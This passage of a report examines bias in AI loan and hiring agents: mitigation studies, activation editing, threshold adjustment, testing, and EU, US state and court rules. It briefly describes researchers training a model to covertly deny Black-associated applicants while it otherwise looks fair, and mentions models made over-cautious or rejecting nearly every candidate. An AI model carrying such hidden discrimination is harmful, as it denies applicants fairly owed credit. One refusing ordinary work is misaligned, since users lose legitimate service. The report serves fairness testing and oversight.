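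The fourth model, Mistral-7B, had almost no gap in denials, but its reasons for denial differed by area. When it denied both versions of an application from a Hispanic area in New York, it cited "Other", a vague reason that applicants cannot easily challenge or act on, in 51.3% of the original versions and 7.7% of the white-area versions.

These models were not given credit scores, which may have made them rely more on the neighbourhood. The prompt also stated the area's minority share. A lender could leave that field out, although a model might still infer something similar from a postcode.

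### Telling the model to be fair

Instructions against bias work well in simple tests. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested four, from a short reminder of discrimination law to a long statement on fair hiring. The models decided whether to interview candidates whose résumés differed only in signs of race or sex. With a basic prompt and one of these instructions, the racial gap in interview rates was below two percentage points in all four open models.

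Karvonen and Marks then kept the instructions against bias but added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Mistral Small's racial gap rose from 2 to 11 points, and gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gaps reached 12 points when averaged over the four instructions, and 15 for some combinations of model, added details and instruction. Every gap that emerged favoured Black candidates over white ones or women over men. Removing the diversity language from Meta's culture description made little difference.

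Asking for brief reasoning eliminated the gap in the three commercial models, but the gap returned when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For that test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet, which had rejected nearly everyone. An employer could therefore test a prompt, find no bias, and then introduce bias by adding a sentence about selectivity.

The added details also made the decisions harder. The four open models accepted 86% to 95% of candidates in the simple test but only 40% to 83% in the realistic one, so part of the increase in bias may come from more borderline cases. The simple test still understated the bias. The bank should test the loan agent with its full instructions and with test applications that it declines about as often as real ones.

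Two more hiring studies found instructions unreliable. Hoffstedde and colleagues told models to ignore the candidate's name and sex completely, but this did not significantly reduce the gap. The confidence interval allows for a reduction of up to about two-fifths, so the instruction did not eliminate the bias.

In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models from 2023 and early 2024 to act as hiring managers. They tested whether bias fell when they asked the models for reasons, or told them that the company valued diversity, equity and inclusion and that they must evaluate everyone fairly. Neither method reduced bias consistently. GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference between candidates with different pronouns until the researchers added the fairness statement, which produced a very large difference. Asking for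 reasons also made models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone.

Tan and colleagues found that newer models were just as inconsistent. Asking for a short explanation reduced bias in some models but increased it in others, and on average bias rose slightly.

In the mortgage study, telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the neighbourhood and consider only the applicant's finances cut its average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points. Telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. A reminder to comply with fair-lending law widened Qwen2.5-7B's gap and made all four models more likely to use "Other" disproportionately for minority areas. Agarwal and colleagues did not use the models' usual chat format, which may have weakened the instructions, so these figures are uncertain. But an instruction is easy to try, and the bank can keep one that passes its own tests.

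### Fine-tuning the model

Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on chosen examples. One method builds on reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rewards good answers to make them more likely. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) modifies the rewards so that two versions of a request that differ only in demographic details have the same expected reward. The method uses about 2,500 pairs, each labeled to show whether those details should affect the answer, since a person's sex, for example, can matter to a medical question. It made answers more consistent across groups without reducing their quality, whereas ordinary training perpetuated existing bias.

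Other training methods can make bias worse. *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested how often models described people in various occupations as women. In the United States, 21% of software developers are women, but the original model described them as women only 8% of the time. After direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, the figure fell to zero. A method designed to match a target distribution did better. The study measured generated descriptions, not decisions, so the bank can't assume either result would apply to its loan decisions.

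*Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that fine-tuning usually requires access to the model's weights and substantial computing power, and can make a model so cautious that it refuses harmless requests. Some providers offer fine-tuning as a service, but their customers may not control the training method.

A fine-tuned model can also become unfair later. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, a preliminary study by two Bank of England staff writing in a personal capacity, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) found a model that approved mortgages at nearly equal rates under Black- and white-associated names. They made it discriminate by training only a tiny fraction of its weights to deny Black-associated applicants. Because this was deliberate, the result doesn't show how often ordinary fine-tuning would cause the same problem. It does give the bank a reason to repeat its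 bias tests after any fine-tuning, even if the purpose was only to improve how the agent reads payslips.

### Editing the model's internal activity

As a model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks looked for a pattern in these numbers that differed by race or sex, and neutralised it while the model made decisions.

They first ran the model on made-up scenarios with people from two groups, such as men and women, and averaged the activations for each group to get r₊ and r₋. The difference, r₊ − r₋, shows how the activations change between the two groups. They divided each number in this difference by its standard deviation, so that highly variable numbers did not dominate, and scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction, u.

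An activation v has a position along that direction, v·u, which comes from multiplying the matching numbers in v and u and adding the results. The neutral position, b, is halfway between the two group averages:

b = (r₊·u + r₋·u) / 2

The edit moves every activation to that neutral position and leaves the rest of it unchanged:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Suppose a model has only two numbers per activation, u is (0.6, 0.8), and b is 2. The same loan application produces the activation (5, 0) when the applicant is named Greg and (3.8, −1.6) when the applicant is named Emily.

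- Greg's position is 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3, so the edit subtracts u once and gives (4.4, −0.8).
- Emily's position is 3.8 × 0.6 − 1.6 × 0.8 = 1, so the edit adds u once and also gives (4.4, −0.8).

The model can no longer distinguish the two applications. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, and names can affect them in more than one direction, so the edit usually removes only part of the difference. Karvonen and Marks applied the edit for both race and sex, in every layer and at every position in the text.

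In the realistic hiring tests, the edit reduced gaps to below 2.5 points in every case and usually below one. It also worked when the only sign of race was membership of an alumni group for a college such as Morehouse, which is historically Black, or Emory, which is predominantly white. The directions used for the edit came from separate scenarios, so it is less likely that the edit only suited one set of résumés.

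The table shows the side effects for the four open models. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The last column shows the share of candidates each model would select for an interview in the realistic test.

| Model | MMLU score, before and after | Candidates interviewed, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
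| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

Bias correction is unlikely to explain all of Gemma-3 12B's 13.5-point increase in interview rate, although Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to it. Closing average gaps of 12 points for both race and sex would raise the interview rate by only about 12 points, even if it were done entirely by accepting more people from the groups with lower interview rates. The edit probably made this model more lenient in general. MMLU would not detect that, and the résumés had no reference answers for checking whether the decisions got better or worse.

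A bank that uses a commercial model through its provider's interface cannot read or change the activations, which exist only on the provider's computers. To use this method, it would have to run an open model itself or persuade the provider to offer the edit. This is a serious limitation, because many companies build agents on commercial models. The method is also less mature than the results may suggest. Karvonen and Marks tested only two racial groups and two sexes, and they cite an earlier edit that halved bias but generalised poorly to new prompt formats. *Fairness Pruning* looks for individual neurons that respond to demographic details, but so far only in much smaller models.

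### Adjusting thresholds afterwards

If an agent gives each application a score, the bank can leave the model alone and change how it uses the score. Normally everyone faces the same threshold. *A Blended Likelihood Approach for Achieving Fairness Using Naive Bayes* (2026) describes the alternative, in which each group g has its own threshold, τ_g, and the system approves a member of that group when

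score ≥ τ_g

Suppose 95% of the men who should advance score at least 60, but only 80% of the women who should advance score that high. Lowering the women's threshold to 52 might raise that 80% to 95%. It would probably also advance more women who should not advance.

Adjusting a model's decisions after it makes them requires no access to its weights. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) does this for closed language models, using the probabilities they assign to each possible answer. The provider has to make those probabilities available, and the bank needs labelled examples from every group.

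Changing a single threshold for everyone is much less useful, because it moves all groups in the same direction. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) tested this on a vendor's early-warning system that flagged men and women at rates about 63 percentage points apart. The gap barely changed, no matter how much weight the tuning method gave to fairness. Fitting a separate model to each group's scores also reproduced almost the same decisions for the larger groups.

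Separate thresholds for men and women do not suit the loan agent well. If it wrongly declines women because it misreads their income, a lower threshold for women would advance some of them but leave the income figure wrong. The bank would also need to know each applicant's sex when deciding, and lenders are generally not allowed to ask for it.

### Changing the workflow

The bank can also give the model less to decide. A language model could extract the income and repayment figures, and ordinary code could then apply the 20% and 40% rules. Lee Grant's grammar mistakes could then cause a decline only if they led the model to extract the wrong figures. The bank could check the extracted figures against the original documents for each group.

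Staff should write the code for decision rules themselves or review it carefully. *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) examined such code written by models and found that restricting which personal attributes the rules used was not enough. Showing the model worked examples of careful reasoning reduced bias more, including on credit data.

Fixed criteria are harder to apply to work that needs judgement, such as choosing a manager, but an employer can still avoid exaggerating small differences in scores. Tan and colleagues had models score nearly identical résumés out of 100 and shortlisted only those with the top score, so losing a single point was enough to exclude a candidate. If an employer shortlisted everyone above a set pass mark, small differences would matter only for candidates near the mark.

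Fixed rules can also be unfair. A rule that declined anyone with a recent employment gap would treat every file consistently but still exclude many more women than men. Human review does not reliably correct unfair rules or biased agents, since the professionals studied by Gaudeul and colleagues followed biased recommendations as readily as fair ones. Reviewers are more useful for finding information missing from the file, as when Reed's loan officer learned about her unpaid leave.

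### Should a bank use demographic data to correct outcomes?

Separate thresholds raise a dispute that also affects other methods. One side argues that a bank can't treat groups fairly by ignoring group membership, because proxies remain after it deletes race and sex, and the same score may correspond to different repayment rates in different groups. If women with a score of 55 repay as often as men with a score of 60, a single threshold of 60 turns away women who are as good a risk as men it accepts. Supporters can also point to disparate impact, the legal theory that a neutral rule may be discriminatory if it disadvantages one group disproportionately.

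Opponents of separate thresholds argue that two people with identical finances should get the same decision. With separate thresholds, a man who scored 55 would be declined because he was a man. Sharma explains that using a protected trait to make decisions is the core of disparate treatment, the other main theory of discrimination in US law. The bank would also have to collect sensitive data or guess at it, and wrong guesses would give some applicants the wrong threshold.

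Lenders also disagree about how much accuracy to give up. They can search for a "less discriminatory alternative", a model that serves the same purpose with a smaller gap between groups. Sharma cites the argument that a lender need not adopt an alternative that fails to meet its business objective. Because lenders largely define that objective themselves, this gives them some room to keep their existing models.

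One compromise is to use demographic data for testing and development but not for individual decisions. Sharma's adjustment uses group membership only to identify proxies and train the correction. Karvonen and Marks used labelled examples to find the directions for race and sex, then applied the same edit to every candidate without needing to know their group. This answers the objection to separate thresholds, but not every legal question about choosing a model partly for its effects on different groups.

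For the loan agent, the compromise is clearly better than separate thresholds. The bank can use demographic data to find that the agent misreads some women's income, then correct how it reads income for all applicants. If the remaining gap comes from the bank's policy, the bank should reconsider that policy openly instead of having software offset it.

### Checking that a fix works and lasts

The bank should compare the agent before and after a fix on the same applications, including some that were not used to develop the fix. Suppose 1,000 applications each appear once under a man's name and once under a woman's. Before the fix, the agent favours the man in 80 pairs and the woman in 30, a gap of five percentage points. Afterwards, it favours the man in 45 pairs and the woman in 35, a gap of one point.

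The margin of error on that one-point gap is about 1.8 points, so the true gap could be as large as 2.8 points. The fix clearly helped, but a bank with a two-point limit could not yet say that the agent met it. The bank would need about 3,100 pairs to show that, assuming the rates stayed the same.

A name-swap test cannot evaluate the removal of names, because both versions become identical. To test that fix, the bank has to vary the details that remain, such as employment gaps, languages and colleges. It should also check for side effects that a smaller gap would hide:

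- whether accuracy against the reference answers fell in any group;
- whether the agent now advances, refers or refuses many more applications overall;
- whether it gives one group vaguer or more numerous reasons for a decline.

A fix that passes these tests may stop working when the developer updates the model. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) compared four successive training stages of one model, OLMo 3, and found that gender bias shifted more than the slight surplus of female words in the fine-tuning data could explain. A developer's description of its training data would therefore be a poor substitute for a new test.

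The bank should keep the old model available until the new one has passed the full set of tests. It should also rerun the tests whenever it edits the agent's instructions, because a few added sentences brought bias back in the hiring tests. After a model update, the bank would have to find the directions for race and sex again before making an internal edit, because they are specific to one set of weights. Between updates, it can track decisions and reasons by group, using self-test data where the law allows, because new kinds of applicants may bring proxies that its test files do not contain.

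## What do laws and standards require?

Laws on automated decisions mostly require companies to keep records, inform the people affected and let someone intervene. Few require a company to measure how often its agent is right or check whether it treats groups equally. The European Union has the most detailed rules, but the ones most relevant to the loan agent do not apply until December 2027.

### The EU's duties for high-risk systems

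The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring and in assessing people's credit. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The earlier date applies to credit assessment, according to the National Law Review.

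The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer.

| Duty | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Achieve an "appropriate" level and declare it in the instructions for use | Follow the instructions and monitor the system |
| Logging | Build in automatic logging and keep any logs it controls | Keep any logs it controls for at least six months |
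| Bias in data | Look for biases in the data used to develop the system, and prevent and correct them | Make sure any input data it controls is relevant and representative |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can oversee it | Assign people with the competence, training and authority to do so |

The bank might have to do both. If it buys a general platform and turns it into a lending agent by adding its own instructions and policy, it could count as the provider of a new high-risk system.

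The European Commission's *Article 15* sets no minimum accuracy and does not prescribe a metric. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* reproduces the three purposes that logs must serve: identifying risks and substantial changes, supporting the provider's monitoring after sale, and letting the deployer monitor the system. But appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out that the Act does not specify which data to record. A bank could therefore log every income check without the result, but it would have to argue that such logs serve the three purposes.

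The European Commission's *Article 26* sets six months as the minimum for keeping logs and requires a period that suits the system's purpose. Six months of logs would not help Dana Reed if she complained after a year, but a suitable period for a loan that takes years to repay should be much longer. Financial institutions must also keep the logs with the other documents that financial law requires.

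The July regulation also now lets deployers process specially protected data, such as ethnicity and religion, to detect and correct bias. They may do this only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work, and they must delete the protected data once they have corrected the bias. The bank could then compare outcomes by ethnicity without guessing it from surnames and addresses. But the regulation says the permission "does not create any obligation" to run such a test.

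Systems already in use on the start date are exempt until their design changes significantly. A bank that launched its agent in November 2027 could therefore avoid the new duties for some time. How long may depend on whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change, since developers release new models several times a year.

### Complying without knowing

Suppose a seller tests its lending agent mostly on salaried applicants and truthfully declares an accuracy of 92.5%. The bank that buys it has more self-employed applicants, whose cases the agent gets wrong more often, so the agent's accuracy there is 85%.

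The bank follows the seller's instructions and keeps its logs for seven years. It assigns two trained loan officers to oversee the agent and tells applicants that AI is assessing them. None of this would reveal the missing 7.5 points, because nobody at the bank has compared the agent's decisions with reference answers. The bank also has no data on ethnicity and has never run a name-swap test, so it doesn't know whether the agent is fair.

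If a regulator objected that the bank had failed to monitor its agent, the bank could answer that it follows the internal governance rules in financial services law, because the AI Act treats a financial institution that does so as having met the basic monitoring duty. Those rules may require the bank to validate its credit models, but that requirement would then come from financial services law rather than the AI Act.

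Compliance checklists can record that accuracy was documented without showing whether it is adequate. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a yes-or-no list, includes an item on whether the system "has documented its accuracy, error rates and limits". An agent with a documented accuracy of 60% would get the same tick as one with 99%.

The oversight duty has a similar weakness, since a company can appoint reviewers without measuring how many errors they catch. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that companies often treat an organisational chart as proof of oversight. It recommends naming the reviewer, defining what triggers an intervention, and recording what happens when the system behaves abnormally. The bank would still need to plant errors to test how many its officers catch.

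### Hiring audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, allows employers to use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, and the employer publishes a summary.

The law doesn't set a minimum impact ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.60 can keep using the tool under this law, though the figure might help an applicant who sues for discrimination. The required ratios don't cover age or disability, and the audit doesn't test accuracy. A tool that picked candidates at random would get ratios close to 1.00 if it screened enough people.

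Enforcement has been weak. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, gives the maximum fine as $1,500 per violation per day and cites a state comptroller's audit from December 2025. The city department responsible had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Employers can also decide that the law does not apply to them, because it covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement.

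### Colorado, California and Connecticut

Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required companies to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but it never took effect. Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026) reports that a federal court blocked enforcement of the 2024 law on 27 April 2026. On 14 May, the governor signed a replacement that omits this duty, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026).

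Colorado's new AI law starts on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) lists lending among these decisions. Companies must tell people before using such a tool. They must also explain an unfavourable outcome within 30 days or risk penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* (2026). People can correct wrong data and, in some cases, get a human review.

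These rights would help Lee Grant challenge a wrongful decline. They are much less useful for finding bias, because it cannot be seen in a single decision. The privacy group EPIC also objects that the law exempts many industries likely to use these tools, and that only the attorney general can enforce it. The bank would have to check whether an exemption applies to it.

California applies its existing discrimination law to automated hiring tools. Regulations in force since October 2025 require employers to keep data from these tools for four years. They do not require employers to test for bias, but a court can consider whether an employer tested, how well, and what it did about the results. This gives employers a reason to test well rather than just obtain an audit, which is the main incentive under New York's law.

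According to Mills, a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 bars employers from defending themselves against discrimination claims by blaming AI software.

### Reasons for refusing a loan

US lenders have a much older duty that already applies to the loan agent. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that declines an application must give the applicant the specific principal reasons, or tell the applicant how to request them. A statement that the applicant failed the bank's internal standards is too vague. The reasons must also accurately describe the factors the lender considered.

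That last requirement is difficult for an agent to meet. In its note on Grant's application, the agent gave existing debts as the reason, but the replays suggested that grammar mistakes had more influence. If the bank copied the note into its letter, the letter would be specific and clear but probably wrong. The bank can meet the duty much more safely if ordinary code applies the 40% rule, because the calculation is then the reason for a decline. The bank would still need to check that the agent had extracted the right figures.

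### *Mobley v. Workday*

In the most important US court case on AI screening, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells human-resources software, in 2023. He and other job applicants allege that its tools screened people out because of race, sex, age or disability. Workday denies this and says employers make the decisions.

The central legal question is whether a software seller can be liable for discrimination in its customers' hiring. In 2024, Judge Rita Lin let a case against Workday proceed on the theory that the company was the employers' agent, meaning it acted on their behalf. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) says this could lead to much wider liability for AI vendors. In May 2025, Lin gave preliminary approval for people over 40 to join a collective age discrimination claim.

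Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that Lin went further in a June 2026 ruling. She allowed claims under California law even from people outside the state who had applied for jobs elsewhere, because Workday had allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She also allowed a claim that the software uses signs of illness or disability, such as gaps in employment.

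More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up this group and to refuse class status for the other claims, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

Workday's arguments depend heavily on missing records. It says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined the case, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data contained no ages. It also says applicants reported the same outcomes at 112 employers that turned on a disputed feature as at nearly 500 that did not. That comparison could be strong evidence for Workday, but applicants' reports would be a poor way to detect a moderate effect, because rejection and silence are common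 in any hiring process. A log of which applications each feature scored, and the outcomes, would be far more informative.

Missing data can also hurt a seller, because a seller that cannot show which applicants its tool scored cannot use those scores to show that it treated them fairly. Lawyers on Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* advise employers to audit outcomes regularly and to check their contracts for audit rights and for who pays if a claim succeeds. This advice also suits the bank, although the case concerns employment law and does not settle who is liable for a lending agent.

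Private lawsuits matter more because federal agencies have pulled back. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported Mobley earlier in the case. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that in April 2025 President Trump ordered the commission and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil-rights enforcement. The order did not abolish private claims, but Workday has challenged those too. The trade publication HR Dive reports that in January 2026 Workday argued, citing two appeals courts, that federal age law does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims.

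### Standards and certificates

Companies often cite standards to show that an agent is well governed. Today's standards are voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires them, and they differ in how much testing they involve.

The EU plans "harmonised" standards for the AI Act, and a provider that follows one will be presumed to meet the corresponding duty in the Act. Delays to these standards were a main reason for postponing the duties for high-risk AI systems. The postponement should give the standards committee time to publish them, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

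The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have worked on a standard for how AI systems log events, ISO/IEC 24970. Following it could make the loan agent's traces more complete, but wouldn't show whether its decisions were right. NIST, the US standards agency, publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework and does not certify companies against it. Its agent standards initiative, which began in 2026, focuses on security, identity and making agents work together, which matter more for preventing another PocketOS deletion than for judging loan applications.

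AIUC-1 is a private standard written for AI agents. It covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, data protection and wider harms to society. Certification includes outside testing for problems such as made-up answers and unsafe tool calls. Credo AI, which sells AI governance software and has built the standard into its product, promotes it as a path to independent audit. Outside testing is more useful than a written promise, but a tester without the bank's policy and reference answers could confirm that the agent rarely invents facts and still not know that it should refer Reed.

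The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) makes auditability one of ten principles for managing the risks of agents, along with others such as human oversight and traceable identity. It describes practices that companies can draw on and warns that some rest on much weaker evidence than others. Because it is a scientific consensus, a company cannot be certified against it, and the bank would learn little from a company's claim to follow the auditability principle without seeing a sample trace.

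### Are the rules too costly and too vague?

Companies complain that such laws are expensive and their requirements unclear, and both complaints have influenced lawmakers. Many in the technology industry warned that Colorado's first law would drive companies out of the state, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. The EU acknowledged in its July regulation that late standards made compliance more burdensome than expected.

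The complaint about cost is weak for a large lender. If an officer's review costs $15, checking 200 random decisions a month costs $36,000 a year. An agent that handles 50,000 applications a year at 80% accuracy makes 10,000 errors, which at $150 each cost $1.5 million. The reviews would pay for themselves if they helped the bank prevent 240 of those errors. A lender with 2,000 applications a year needs almost as large a sample to get the same precision, so its reviews would cost much more per application. Rules that allow small companies to check less often would be reasonable.

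The stronger complaint about the EU AI Act is that it is vague. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the article that also covers accuracy. The appliedAI Institute notes in *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* that the Act does not clearly define those three terms. A provider therefore cannot tell from the text whether 85% accuracy is enough for a lending agent.

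Supporters of flexible wording can reply that no single accuracy figure would suit both a lending agent and a medical device, and that a fixed metric would soon be out of date. That is a good reason not to set a number, but the law should still cover how accuracy is measured. It could require providers to report, with every declared accuracy figure, the number of test cases, how they chose them, who supplied the reference answers, and separate results for the main kinds of applicant. Under such a law, the seller in the earlier example would have had to disclose the agent's lower accuracy on self-employed applicants. Until a law or standard requires this information, the bank can require it in its contract.
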